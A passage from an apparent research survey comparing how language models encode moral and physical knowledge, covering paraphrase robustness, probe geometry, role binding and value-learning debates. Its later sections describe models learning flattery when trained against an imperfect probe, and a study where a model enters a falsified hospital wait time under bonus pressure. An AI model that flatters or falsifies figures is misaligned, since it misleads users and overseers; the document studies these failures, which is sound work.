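A 17-point fall means that at least 17% of the answers changed, but a 1-point fall could involve even more changes that mostly cancel out. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), paraphrasing factual and mathematical questions changed overall accuracy only modestly, but models switched between right and wrong answers, in some cases on 23% of questions or more.

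In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) tested 34 models on true paraphrases of questions, including some that are partly about the physical world. They wrote five paraphrases of each question in six benchmarks, which included elementary science questions and HellaSwag, a test of how an everyday scene continues. They left out PIQA because it has only two options per question. Accuracy fell significantly on the paraphrases, but the ranking of the models stayed fairly stable. The models always gave their most probable answer, so random sampling did not affect the results.

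We can't compare these results directly with the 7.5% for irrelevant edits to moral conflicts. A fall in accuracy leaves out changes that cancel, and a count of questions with mixed answers grows with the number of paraphrases. If each of five paraphrases changed an answer independently with probability f, the share of questions affected would be

1 − (1 − f)⁵

If f were 7.5%, for example, that share would be about 32%. The moral study also used longer texts, more answer options and different models, so these results do not show whether small wording changes affect physical answers more or less than moral ones.

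According to *HellaSwag-Pro* (2025), GPT-4o could answer a commonsense question correctly and then fail a reversed version that relied on the same knowledge. This fits the unevenness view, since answers to physical questions, like answers to moral ones, depend on how the question is asked.

A direct comparison would test the same model on PIQA and on a set of clear moral cases where it is equally accurate, using the same kinds of paraphrases and opposing notes for both. Equal accuracy would also make A meaningful in both domains.

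### When a verdict should change

A model should sometimes change its verdict, though every change has so far counted as a failure. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) propose that verdicts should change when the morally relevant facts change and otherwise stay the same. They put nine frontier models in charge of three simulated tasks. In one, a model monitoring a factory detects a chemical leak but has orders to wait for legal review. They wrote each task in five paraphrases at five levels of severity, and ran each model 100 times on every combination.

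As a leak gets worse, a model may keep its verdict or switch once, but it should not switch back and forth. We could apply the same test to a crate that gets heavier in five steps, asking each time whether a child could lift it. We don't need to know the correct answer at any step to run either test.

To separate the effect of wording from chance, Libert and colleagues compute

variance due to wording = (variance of the verdict rates across paraphrases) − p(1 − p)/n

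With 100 runs per paraphrase and an average verdict rate near 50%, chance alone typically moves the rate by about 5 percentage points. In the worst case, paraphrasing moved it by 99 points. No model was coherent on all three tasks. But the researchers chose tasks in which both actions are defensible, so the results are only weak evidence about ordinary wrongs such as theft.

A model's response is harder to judge when some people consider the change to the dilemma relevant. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, varied dilemmas about breaking a rule, for example by replacing a stranger in need with a family member. Nearly all of their 22 models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Question format and option order are unlikely to explain these shifts, because the results were averaged over three formats and both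 orders.

People's judgments also shifted with context. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the scenarios, willingness to break the rule rose by 12 points when family was involved, 11 when the text described suffering vividly, and 8 when it spelled out the benefits. Spelling out the benefits had the largest effect on most models but the smallest of these three effects on people.

Someone who thinks morality requires strict impartiality would count the family effect as a mistake, while many others would see it as proper loyalty. People seldom disagree in this way about physical questions. The colour of a crate does not affect whether a shelf will hold it, and anyone can test this. A researcher can therefore count unjustified changes in physical answers without taking sides, but can do so for moral answers only where people agree about what is relevant.

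Even Kim and Flanigan's notes carry some relevant information. If moral knowledge is knowledge of what people judge right or wrong, a credible report that nearly everyone chose option B is direct evidence about the answer to a moral question, but only indirect evidence about the answer to a factual one. A model that followed this reasoning would give majorities more weight, relative to experts, on moral questions than on factual ones. But across the nine models, experts had more influence than majorities by the same margin in both domains, about 6 points in HCR.

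## Do complex cases build on simple ones?

Sauter and Schirmer's dilemmas set a rule against the needs of a family member, and most real moral cases also combine several considerations. No body of text covers every combination of moral concerns or every arrangement of physical objects, so a model that handles new cases presumably does so by combining parts it has already learned.

Some of this building is just adding concepts together. A cup that is above and to the left of a plate is above it and also left of it. If a model encoded this in the simplest way, its directions would satisfy

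v(above and left) = v(above) + v(left)

Other cases need binding, which means keeping track of who or what plays which role. A plain sum cannot do this. "The tiger punched the panther" and "The panther punched the tiger" contain the same words, so adding up one vector per word gives the same total for both. The model has to treat an animal differently when it is the attacker, for instance by multiplying the attacker's vector by one matrix, A, and the victim's by another, P:

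h = A(tiger) + P(panther)

Swapping the animals then changes h by (A − P)(panther − tiger), which is zero if A and P are the same. Moral judgment needs adding because a dilemma can involve care and authority at once, and binding because it matters who betrayed whom.

### Above plus left

In *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan and colleagues tested adding directions for spatial relations. They generated sentences such as "The cup is above the table" from 61 household objects and six relations, then ran them through an instruction-tuned Llama model with 3 billion parameters and recorded its activations at the last word of each sentence. Linear probes identified the relation almost perfectly, and each probe's weights gave a direction for its relation.

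If the model had a tidy coordinate system, the direction for "below" would be the exact reverse of the direction for "above". Tehenan and colleagues measured how close each pair of opposites came to this, first in the full 3,072-dimensional space and then in a much smaller space found by running PCA on the relation directions. They also steered the model along each relation's direction and asked it where an object was. The cosines below come from layer 24 of 28, and a cosine of 1 means the two directions are exact opposites.

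| Opposites | Cosine, full space | Cosine, after PCA | Steering success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above, below | 0.45 | 0.978 | 100%, 100% |
| Left, right | 0.96 | 0.997 | 100%, 79% |
| In front, behind | 0.11 | 0.995 | 62%, 5% |

Only left and right are close to exact opposites in the full space. The steering results look strong for four of the six relations. But Tehenan and colleagues added the vector at the final token, just before the model answered, and counted a success whenever the right word appeared. A vector that only made the word "above" more probable would pass this test, and they report no comparison with random directions. They suggest that "in front of" is harder to steer because it takes several tokens, but that can't explain why "behind", a single word, did far worse.

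To test whether spatial relations add, they compared diagonal relations, such as "above and left", with the sum of their two parts. Across the four diagonals that combine above or below with left or right, the mean cosine was 0.395 in the full space and 0.993 after PCA. Judged by the PCA result, the model adds spatial relations almost perfectly.

The figures differ so much because PCA discards most of the diagonal's vector. It keeps the dimensions that the simple relations use, so the sum of two simple relations lies almost entirely in the space that remains. If it lies there completely, then

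full cosine = reduced cosine × (length of the diagonal's vector inside the reduced space / its whole length)

The ratio of lengths is therefore 0.395 / 0.993, or about 0.40. Squaring it shows that about 16% of the diagonal vector's squared length is in the reduced space. Neither part predicts the other 84%, though some of that may just reflect wording, because a sentence about a diagonal needs extra words.

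The part that remains is still informative, because all four diagonals came within 8.4 degrees of the sum of their parts, and a random direction in a plane would come that close only about 5% of the time. The model seems to place "above and left" between "above" and "left". The fit is looser when the relations include depth. Over 12 diagonals in three dimensions, the mean cosine was 0.34 in the full space and 0.93 after PCA, and the worst diagonal was off by 34 degrees.

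Tehenan and colleagues did not test whether steering the model with the sum of the vectors for "above" and "left" makes it answer "above and to the left". That test would show whether the model uses the combination.

### Care plus authority

In *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, Reblitz-Richardson ran a moral counterpart using 300 short dilemmas, 20 for each of the 15 possible pairs of six moral foundations. In one that sets care against authority, a nurse gives a dying patient an unapproved painkiller because following protocol would mean hours more agony.

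For each pair of foundations, a probe learned to tell the dilemmas from matched neutral sentences. Reblitz-Richardson then asked how much of that probe's direction, d, lies in the plane through the directions of its two foundations, which came from the six single-foundation probes:

S = (length of d's projection onto the plane)² / (length of d)²

S is 1 if the dilemma's direction is a weighted sum of the directions for the two foundations it involves, and 0 if it is perpendicular to both. In a base model of about 1 billion parameters, S averaged 0.118 at the best layer for each pair. Replacing those two foundations with two that the dilemma doesn't involve gave 0.044. This is a better baseline than a random direction, which would score about 0.001, because the foundation directions all overlap with one another.

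Picking the best layer inflates these figures. Averaged over all layers, S was 0.091 for the right foundations and 0.039 for the wrong ones. The gap also appeared in a dense model with 7 billion parameters (0.090 against 0.032 at the best layers) and in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token (0.118 against 0.045).

We can turn these shares back into cosines. If d has the same cosine r with both foundation directions, and those two have a cosine of c with each other, then

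S = 2r² / (1 + c)

With c at about 0.26, the layer averages give an r of 0.24 for the foundations in the dilemma and 0.16 for the others. So the direction for care-authority dilemmas is only a little closer to care and authority than to loyalty and sanctity. But the difference appears at every layer, and dilemma types that share a foundation also have more similar directions than those that don't (a mean cosine of 0.27 against 0.20 at layer 13).

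These cosines may be low mainly because the method is noisy. In the 7-billion-parameter model, Reblitz-Richardson found two directions for each foundation, one from the main dataset and one from the vignettes, and the cosine between them was only 0.07 to 0.21. A dilemma's direction has a cosine of about 0.23 with the direction for each of its parts. Dilemmas are therefore at least as similar to their foundations as two directions for the same foundation are to each other, although the two comparisons found directions in different ways.

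Reblitz-Richardson offers two explanations for the remaining 88% of the dilemma directions. The dilemmas are stories while the foundation sentences are plain statements, so some of the difference is probably style. The model may also represent the conflict between the two concerns as well as the concerns themselves. Stories in which care and authority support the same act would help separate these explanations, because they would have the style of the dilemmas without the conflict.

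### The two sums side by side

The 0.993 for space is a cosine in a reduced space, while the 0.118 for morality is a share of squared length in the full space, so the two can't be compared directly. The full-space spatial cosine is 0.395, and squaring it gives about 0.16, which is on the same scale as the moral figure. For the 12 diagonals in three dimensions, the average squared cosine is 0.12.

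Reblitz-Richardson projected the dilemma directions onto the space spanned by all six foundation directions, which contained 0.109 of their squared length on average. The plane of the correct two foundations contained 0.091. If the larger space includes that plane, then about 83% of the projected directions' squared length lies in the plane, which corresponds to a cosine of √0.83, or 0.91, between a projected direction and the plane.

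| Measure | Spatial relations | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| Share explained by the parts, full space | 0.16 (four diagonals), 0.12 (twelve) | 0.12 (best layers), 0.09 (all layers) |
| Share explained by the wrong parts | Not measured | 0.04 |
| Cosine within the reduced space | 0.99 (four diagonals), 0.93 (twelve) | About 0.91 |

In both domains, the parts explain little of the whole vector but most of the portion that lies in the space they define. Most of the apparent gap between 0.993 and 0.118 therefore comes from the reduction step, which supports the view that models encode moral and physical knowledge the same way.

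The match is rough, though, because Tehenan and colleagues describe their vectors as averages of activations and test a sum with equal weights, while Reblitz-Richardson used trained probe weights and allowed any weighting of the two foundations. Free weights fit at least as well as equal ones, so scoring the diagonals by the moral method could only raise their share. The increase might be small, since 14 of the 15 dilemma types had about equal weights on their two foundations even though any weighting was allowed. The choice of layer also matters. At layer 16, the twelve diagonals have an average share of 0.18.

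The missing spatial baseline is a bigger gap, because we don't know how much of the 0.16 would appear with any two sentences about position. The spatial sums also come from a single tuned model, while the moral sums come from three base models in one family.

Even with a perfect match, the parts would settle less in a moral case than in a spatial one. If a cup is above and to the left of a plate, those two facts give its direction from the plate. We can know that a dilemma involves care and authority and still not know what the nurse should do. Reblitz-Richardson reads the equal leaning on both foundations as a sign that the model represents the tension without resolving it. But the probes learned only to tell dilemmas from neutral text, and their training labels contained no verdicts, so their directions are a poor guide to whether the model has reached one.

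### A lie and its motive

In an earlier paper, from June 2026, Reblitz-Richardson came closer to testing verdicts. The dataset has 200 handwritten pairs of sentences in which the main action stays the same and a word or two changes, as when a woman lies to protect or to humiliate her brother. The pairs fall into four groups of 50. The first group changes the motive. The second changes the person affected, as when a man gives his last loaf to a hungry or a wealthy stranger. The third changes the consequence, and the fourth is labeled "role reversal".

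After training on other pairs, a classifier that used only the words in each sentence was right 63% of the time. In a stricter test, Reblitz-Richardson trained classifiers on three groups and tested them on the fourth, where most of the changed words were new. The word-only classifier got 60% right. A linear probe on the activations of a fully trained 1-billion-parameter model got 85%, close to its 86% on familiar types of sentence.

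The probe has therefore learned more than a list of words, but it may still be responding to how pleasant the changed word is, because the pairs also include "safe" and "hurt", "welcome" and "unwelcome", and "provide" and "deprive". A probe that detected negative words in general would pass the test without combining anything. The word-only classifier can't rule this out, because it treats words as unrelated, so nothing it learned about "humiliate" helps it with "hurt". Averaged word vectors, which place words with similar meanings close together, would be a better baseline. During training, the probe came to work best in the middle layers. The pleasantness of single words should be available in earlier layers, so this hints that context plays a part.

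Some of the labels also follow the changed word more closely than they follow moral opinion. For example, a judge who accepts a gift to free an innocent prisoner is labeled moral, though many people would call the gift a bribe.

Reblitz-Richardson trained probes on snapshots of the model to find when each ability appears, and dated each one to the first snapshot where probe accuracy, averaged over all layers, reached 70%. The table compares four kinds of sentence pair.

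| What the pairs differ in | Training step | Word-only accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One strongly moral word | 1,000 | 86% |
| One positive or negative adjective | 2,000 | 80% |
| Motive, target, consequence or role | 5,000 | 63% |
| Grammar | 6,000 | 59% |

The third date is an average over four ways of splitting the data, which individually gave steps between 4,000 and 7,000. The dates fall in exactly the order of word-only accuracy, as Reblitz-Richardson points out, so they could simply reflect how well vocabulary alone predicts the answer, rather than the model learning moral words first and how to combine them later. The date also depends on the measure. On the test with an unfamiliar group of sentences, the probe passed 70% by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82% around step 9,000. The study has no physical counterpart, so it can't show whether models learn to combine physical facts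 sooner.

The study also tested how well each encoding withstands noise. Reblitz-Richardson added random numbers to the activations and recorded how much noise it took to push a probe's accuracy below 60%. For the pairs about motives and the like, this tolerance peaked near step 5,000 and had fallen by half at step 36,000. The decline mostly reflected differences in activation size between layers rather than more brittle knowledge. Activations in late layers are about eight times as large as in early ones, so the same noise affects different layers differently. The decline disappeared once Reblitz-Richardson scaled the noise to the size of each layer's activations.

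After this correction, the probe for strongly moral words tolerated 15.0 units of noise at step 36,000, and the probe for motives and the like tolerated 5.9. This doesn't have to mean that the second kind of knowledge is weaker. If a probe's scores follow a bell curve with spread τ, then noise of size σ lowers its accuracy to

accuracy = Φ(z / √(1 + σ²/τ²))

Here Φ converts a distance along the bell curve into a probability, and Φ(z) is the accuracy without noise. If τ is the same for both probes, it takes about 2.3 times as much noise to lower a probe's accuracy from 95% to 60% as from 77% to 60%. The observed ratio is 15.0 / 5.9, or 2.5, so the difference in starting accuracy explains nearly all of the difference in noise tolerance.

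### When the parts do not add up

People may not reach moral judgments by adding up simple parts, so a simple sum may be the wrong thing to look for in language models' moral verdicts. For most people, a motive can turn a bad act into a good one. In two studies with 886 participants, Cantarero and Białek (2025), *Selective (dis)honesty*, found that participants judged people who gave kind but overly positive feedback on poor work as more moral than people who gave honest feedback, though they still preferred to get their own feedback from the honest people. According to research reviewed in *Other-Benefiting Lying Behavior in Preschool Children*, children of three or four already rate lies that help others more positively than lies that harm them.

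Adding the scores of a case's parts can produce a reversal like this. If lying scores −1, protecting someone +2 and humiliating someone −2, then the protective lie scores +1 and the cruel one −3. Adding fails when the effect of one part depends on another.

Suppose a judge can free or jail a prisoner who is innocent or guilty. Most people would say that it is right to free the innocent and jail the guilty, and wrong to do the opposite. Let f and j be the scores for freeing and jailing, and i and g the scores for innocent and guilty, with a positive total meaning "right". The two right acts require

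(f + i) + (j + g) > 0

and the two wrong acts require

(f + g) + (j + i) < 0

The left-hand sides are the same four numbers in a different order, so no choice of scores can satisfy both. A correct rule needs a term for the combination of act and person. Reblitz-Richardson's example of the judge covers only half of this design, freeing the innocent and freeing the guilty. With the other half added, a classifier that gave each word a fixed score could get at most three of the four cases right, and the pleasantness of single words would no longer be enough to find the answer.

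Some physical knowledge has the same structure. A large lid fits a large pot and a small lid fits a small pot, but the mixed pairs don't fit. By the same algebra, fit can't be the sum of one score for the lid and another for the pot. So a similar result for moral knowledge would not by itself show that it differs from physical knowledge. Transformers can also do more than add features, because the MLP in each layer can compute a new one, such as "the lid matches the pot", which a linear probe could then read in later layers.

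It is less clear how often people's moral judgments need such combination terms. In *The Effects of Intent, Outcome, and Causality on Moral Judgments*, the average punishment rating was 4.0 for intentional wrongs and 1.9 for unintentional ones. The researchers expected a combination effect, with intent mattering more when the act caused harm, but they note that earlier studies had not found this effect consistently.

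*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (2019) covers choices from the Moral Machine's self-driving-car dilemmas. The researchers began with a model that gives each group of pedestrians a value and predicts that people will save the group with the higher value. A neural network predicted people's choices better, but adding features to the first model closed much of the gap. Comparing values therefore accounts for much of how people choose in dilemmas as uniform as these, once the model includes the right features.

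People also disagree about how the parts of a moral case combine. Someone who thinks every lie is wrong would reject the label "moral" for the woman who protects her brother, even while agreeing that she lied and that her motive was kind. People don't disagree this way about physical cases like the lid and the pot. The difference view predicts that how the parts combine in moral cases will depend on who is judging, but neither of Reblitz-Richardson's studies can test that, because each uses a single set of labels.

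### Who did what to whom

In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) studied binding in four base models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used sentences that are neither moral nor about spatial layout, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and compared each sentence's activations with those of two variants. One describes the same event in different grammar ("The author was saved by the lawyer"), and the other keeps the grammar but swaps the roles ("The author saved the lawyer").

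People's similarity ratings reflected who did what, whereas the models' activations mostly reflected grammar. Denning and colleagues found little sign of the roles in any subset of the numbers that make up an activation, but some attention heads tracked the roles reliably whatever the grammar. The models can therefore extract who saved whom, but this information has little influence on their overall representation of the sentence. By the same measure, "The guard robbed the widow" and "The widow robbed the guard" would probably look almost identical, although the blame shifts from the guard to the widow.

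In *Who Is Left of Whom?*, Song, Paperno and Gatt examined binding in questions about position. They used vision-language models and the text-only language models inside them. To decide whether one object is to the left or right of another, a model could compute

m = (h_target − h_reference)·v

The target is the object the question asks about, the reference is the object the target is compared with, and v points from left to right. If the cup projects to −1 and the plate to 1, asking about the cup gives −2 (left) and asking about the plate gives 2 (right), so the sign depends on which object is the target even though neither object moves.

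Song and colleagues tested ten vision-language models and their text-only counterparts with pairs of questions that swapped either the two objects' positions or their roles in the question. They counted a pair as correct only if the model answered both questions correctly. Two text-only models nearly always answered "left" or "above", so they scored 50% on single questions and 0% on pairs. For better models, a lower score on pairs needn't mean a problem with binding. One model answered 89% of single questions about photographs correctly and 78% to 81% of pairs, close to the 79% (0.89²) expected if its errors were independent.

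The interventions are more informative. When Song and colleagues swapped the two objects' positions in the activations of three text-only models, 46% to 65% of answers reversed at the best layers, and random directions of the same length had a much weaker effect. They then looked for a direction that encodes whether an object is the target or the reference. They subtracted each object's activation as the reference from its activation as the target, and averaged the results over two question wordings. The wordings mention the objects in opposite orders, so the effect of word order cancels out.

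Pushing against this role direction hurt the models' answers more than random pushes of the same length at right angles to it, and pushing along it improved them. Song and colleagues used directions from artificial scenes to steer three vision-language models and their text-only counterparts on a benchmark of photographs, which they replaced with written descriptions for text input. The share of role-swapped pairs that the models got right rose in all nine combinations of model and input, including from 50.0% to 58.8% in one text-only model. The gains are modest, but they suggest that these models represent an object's role separately from its position, and that some of their mistakes come from a weak role signal.

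No matching result exists for moral roles. The published examples from Reblitz-Richardson's "role reversal" group change a word, such as "innocent" to "guilty", but don't swap the doer and the victim. A closer test would be to tell a model that Ann stole Beth's bicycle and ask whether Ann wronged Beth. Swapping the names in either the story or the question would change the right answer from yes to no, as with the cup and the plate.

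Researchers could then build a role direction from morally neutral events, such as one person following or lifting another, and steer the model along it while it answers the question about the bicycle. If the blame moved from Ann to Beth, the model would be using the same mechanism to work out who is guilty and who lifted whom.

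## What the differences mean for value learning

A model could correctly judge that Ann wronged Beth and still help Ann sell the stolen bicycle. Value learning requires the right conduct as well as the right judgment, so a moral direction that a probe can detect is not enough.

Value learning depends partly on choosing the right target. A direction fitted to ETHICS labels reflects the judgments of that dataset's English-speaking raters, and only on clear-cut cases. A system that serves other people or handles contested cases may need a different target. Copying whatever people prefer wouldn't solve the problem either, because humanity includes sociopaths and sadists, as Dale and Saad note in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*.

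The representation also has to be accurate on new cases, because a system in use will encounter situations that nobody labelled, and some moral probes failed when only the wording changed. It has to stay accurate when a system is trained to score high on the probe that reads it. Normally the probe's score has no effect on the activations, but this training favors whatever activations score highest, even if they are unlike any in the probe's training data. The representation also has to influence what the system does, so that judging an action wrong makes the system less likely to take it.

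A system that designs shelves needs the same four things from its knowledge of weight and strength, but people can more easily agree on its goal because everyone wants the shelf to hold.

### Training against an imperfect direction

Suppose u is the intended direction, scaled to length 1, and researchers have found a probe direction p that has a cosine of 0.8 with it. Then

p = 0.8u + 0.6e

where e is some unintended direction at right angles to u. The angle between p and u is about 37 degrees. If activations were spread evenly in all directions, p and u would put a text on the same side of zero about 80% of the time. A cosine of 0.8 is generous by the standards of the moral experiments, where two directions for the same moral foundation reached only 0.21.

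Now suppose researchers train the model to score high on p. If training moves its activations by a along u and by b along e, the score rises by 0.8a + 0.6b. Large changes damage a model's other abilities, so training usually includes a penalty for them. Let the penalty be

(a² + b²/k) / 2

where k measures how much cheaper it is to move along e than along u. The score minus the penalty is highest at a = 0.8 and b = 0.6k.

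Let u stand for concern for the user's welfare and e for flattery, and suppose each unit of concern does 1 unit of good and each unit of flattery does 0.2 units of harm. If the two are equally easy to change (k = 1), training produces 0.8 units of concern and 0.6 of flattery, for a net benefit of 0.8 − 0.12 = 0.68. If flattery is ten times easier to change (k = 10), training produces 0.8 units of concern and 6 of flattery, for a net benefit of 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4. The model is then worse than before training, yet its probe score has risen by 4.24, compared with 1.0 when k = 1.

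The amount of pressure matters too. If harm grows with the square of flattery, say as 0.1b², then pushing a distance t straight along p gives a net benefit of

0.8t − 0.1(0.6t)² = 0.8t − 0.036t²

This is a gain of 3.1 at t = 5 and a loss of 2.5 at t = 25. Researchers who stopped testing at t = 5 could reasonably think the probe was safe to use.

The example is also optimistic because it assumes that p keeps its meaning during training. Training changes the network, which may learn to produce activations that score well on the probe while its later layers rely on something else. The same algebra and the same risk apply to a probe for a physical property, such as the strength of a shelf.

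### Can researchers point at human values?

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) distinguishes learning human values from being able to point to them in the model. A simulation of every molecule in a group of people would predict everything they do, so it must contain their values somewhere. But nobody could use the simulation to give an AI system a goal without first finding which pattern of molecules amounts to those values. Trees would also have to be found in such a simulation, yet trained networks often represent "tree" with a single neuron or direction. Relying on the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth gives a 70% chance that systems trained for prediction will represent human values about as simply.

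The next step is to train such a system on data about what people want. This data is always a proxy, because it records what people said or clicked rather than their values. Wentworth hopes that the easiest way for the system to score well will be to use the representation of human values it already has. For this to work, the data must be good enough to single out those values but noisy enough that the system can't do better by modelling how the data was collected. Wentworth puts the chance of success at 10% to 20% if the representation is simple, and warns that such data may not exist. Multiplying the two estimates gives 7% to 14%, in line with Wentworth's overall estimate of about 10%, which drops to perhaps 5% in the long run.

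More data makes the second condition harder to meet. Suppose two kinds of answer are equally good, but raters prefer the flattering kind 55% of the time. The standard error after n ratings is about 0.5/√n, so after 400 ratings, 55% is two standard errors from an even split. A system trained on many thousands of ratings has enough evidence to learn the raters' weaknesses along with their values.

Wentworth has also suggested "retargeting the search", which would skip this round of training. If a model plans using a general search process, researchers could find its concept of human values and make that concept the goal of the search. Critics doubt that advanced models will contain a single such process. They also object that the plan needs very good interpretability tools, whereas other safety methods could use partial ones. Existing steering experiments fall well short of changing a model's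 goals. The strongest steering of moral foundations changed only the model's answers, moving questionnaire ratings by about half a point.

Wentworth admits that researchers might not recognize the representation of human values if they found it, since nobody knows what kind of object to look for. The experiments on moral directions support this concern. Some suggest that rival moral systems share one axis of endorsement, while others suggest a set of partly overlapping directions for moral foundations. It is not obvious which, if either, a system should maximize.

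### How much a small error matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in the essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) that a future shaped by nearly correct values could be nearly worthless. For example, an AI system with every human value except a dislike of repetition could find the best possible experience and replay it forever.

Whether a small error is ruinous depends on how values combine. Take ten values of equal weight and a direction that leaves one of them out. Its cosine with the correct direction is √(9/10), or 0.95, so by that measure it is much better than the probe in the flattery example. Suppose each value can range from 0 to 1, and a system maximizes nine of them while the tenth falls to 0. If the total is a sum,

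V = x₁ + x₂ + … + x₁₀

the system achieves nine tenths of what was possible. If it is a product,

V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

the system achieves nothing. Yudkowsky's example assumes something closer to a product. Probe accuracy can't tell researchers which is right, because in the ordinary situations that moral datasets describe, hardly anything of value has fallen to zero.

Wentworth expects readers of Yudkowsky to object that human values are a jumble of instincts left by evolution, and so are unlikely to form a natural concept. He replies that trees are also an evolved jumble, yet networks learn a simple concept of them. This is a fair argument that a model can learn human values, but it doesn't address the problem of optimizing for the learned concept. When researchers generate the image that most strongly activates a network's dog detector, they tend to get a tangle of snouts and eyes, even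 though the network recognizes ordinary dogs well and "dog" is a physical, uncontroversial concept.

### Knowing values and having them

In 2023, Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI forecasting and risk, argued that models like GPT-4 had weakened some of these older worries. GPT-4 could judge ordinary moral cases about as sensibly as most people. Earlier writers had treated specifying human values explicitly as a hard problem in its own right. Barnett thought that a model anyone can question about right and wrong came close to providing such a specification.

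Yudkowsky and other critics replied that they had always expected a sufficiently capable AI system to know what people value, and that the hard part was getting the system to act on those values. Barnett had granted that understanding values and caring about them are different, so part of the argument was about what the earlier writers had meant.

The part that isn't historical depends on how the specification would be used. People who consult a model about a dilemma can ignore a silly answer, but a system trained to maximize the model's approval will be pushed toward the silly answers that score well, as in the flattery example. Barnett's evidence is good performance on ordinary cases, which supports consulting a model much better than it supports training a system to maximize the model's approval.

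The essay *alignment is proven tractable* takes a position close to Barnett's. It argues that language models usually follow the spirit of a request and not just the letter. In its example, a child asks where to find the farm that the family dog went to, and a model correctly infers that it should tell the child to ask their parents. The essay still treats choosing values and loading them into a model as separate problems, and it concludes that alignment is tractable but not solved.

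In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic who posts as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future systems. Asked to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and a median human would each want after ideal reflection, Hubinger would find it a close call and probably pick Claude.

### Moral labels without human help

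The method that Alizadeh and colleagues used on base models tests whether moral knowledge is there to be found before anyone trains a model to behave. It searches for the set of labels with the highest score:

score = (sum over texts of log Pr(label | text, all the other labels)) − (penalty for contradictions)

The search starts from a few random labels. It then proposes labels one at a time, repairs contradictions, and usually keeps a change only if the score goes up. The result therefore depends on which concept makes the labels most predictable to the model.

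On the commonsense part of ETHICS, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's own labels were 86% accurate and Mistral-7B's were 96% accurate. Asking the same base models directly gave 65% and 67%. For most parts of ETHICS, training a model on its own labels then worked about as well as training it on human labels. This is good evidence for the first half of Wentworth's story and for Barnett's, since a concept close to the raters' idea of wrongness must be prominent in these models. It is weaker evidence about new cases, because the examples in ETHICS are clear-cut and the models may have seen some of them in training, as the dataset has been public since 2020.

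The concept could again be valence, but if the search had simply found pleasantness, it should have done well on the utilitarian part, where the questions are about which of two experiences is more pleasant. Accuracy was lowest there, at 60% for the small Llama and Mistral models and 82% for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. The prompt may partly explain this, because it first asks which statement is "more useful" and then whether one is "more pleasant".

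The same algorithm had already worked as well as training on correct labels for questions about common misconceptions and for checking arithmetic. The tasks and models differ too much for a close comparison, but moral knowledge seems about as easy to draw out with it as factual knowledge.

Alizadeh and colleagues also tested the method on 8,094 pairings of 38 human rights with 213 kinds of people. Base models made errors in 12% of cases, and the unsupervised labels in 4%. Each pairing comes in two forms, one about the world as it is ("women have the right to equal pay") and one about the world as it should be. Models made fewer errors on the second form. But when a model labels a statement of the first form false, the label may reflect how the group is treated, and the test would count it as a moral error. So someone still had to decide whether to judge the statements by how people are treated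 or by how they should be treated.

### Acting against one's own judgment

*Principled Under Pressure* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) tested the link between judgment and action by asking models for a judgment and a decision about the same situation in separate conversations. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital's administration office. The average emergency room wait was 38 minutes, and a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's, depends on getting it below 30. OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently picked the honest figure when asked which option Dana should choose, but when the prompt put the model in Dana's place, it entered 29 minutes in 20 of 32 runs.

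The main set has 248 scenarios with five kinds of pressure, and each has a matching version without the pressure. A scenario passed screening only if OLMo-3's judgment was stable and the model chose the violation in at least 15% of runs. On the scenarios that passed, OLMo-3 took the action it had judged wrong 19% of the time, which is therefore not the rate for the whole set. On the versions without pressure, the rate was 10%. Some of that 10% comes from the format, since the model reasoned before judging but had to act immediately.

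On scenarios with a result for both versions, pressure added 10 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0 to 19). A more sensitive measure compares the probability the model gives to the violation when acting and when judging. By that measure, pressure added 5.4 points (interval 2.1 to 8.6), so the effect is probably real but small.

Reblitz-Richardson then applied a similar measure to five tuned models on all 586 scenarios, without screening them first. The table shows how many points of probability the pressure added to the gap between acting and judging.

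| Model | Tuned by | Added by pressure | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | Ai2 | 1.8 | 0.8 to 2.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Meta | 2.8 | 2.0 to 3.6 |
| Tulu 3, from the same Llama base | Ai2 | 0.1 | −0.7 to 1.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Alibaba | −0.8 | −2.3 to 0.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, without reasoning | OpenAI | −0.1 | −1.1 to 0.8 |

As a check, Reblitz-Richardson gave each model an operator instruction to commit the violation, which moved the probability by 50 to 62 points. The test could therefore have detected a large gap in any of the models.

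The two Llama models are the most informative pair because they started from identical weights, and so from identical moral knowledge, but only Meta's version shows the gap between judgment and action. Tulu 3 shows none, even after its first stage of tuning. The link between judgment and action therefore depends on how a developer tunes a model. Similarly, a narrator's framing affected how the tuned Gemma model acted but had no visible effect on its base version's answers.

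A model can have no gap between its judgments and its actions and still behave badly, so a stronger link between the two helps people only if it leads to the right target. A model that approves of the false figure and then enters it is consistent, and the screen dropped 22 scenarios in which OLMo-3 did something like this. Reasoning about the stakes before acting brought both of the affected models closer to their own judgments, but it still pushed OLMo-3 towards following a written rule when doing so would harm an absent third party.

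The study has no physical scenarios. In a matching test, the model would first be asked which of two shelves a worker should use for a heavy crate, then make the choice itself, with a bonus for choosing the weaker shelf. Reblitz-Richardson cites other work on gaps between knowing and doing in tasks unrelated to morality, so there is no strong reason to expect the gap to be zero in physical scenarios.

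### How far alignment training carries over

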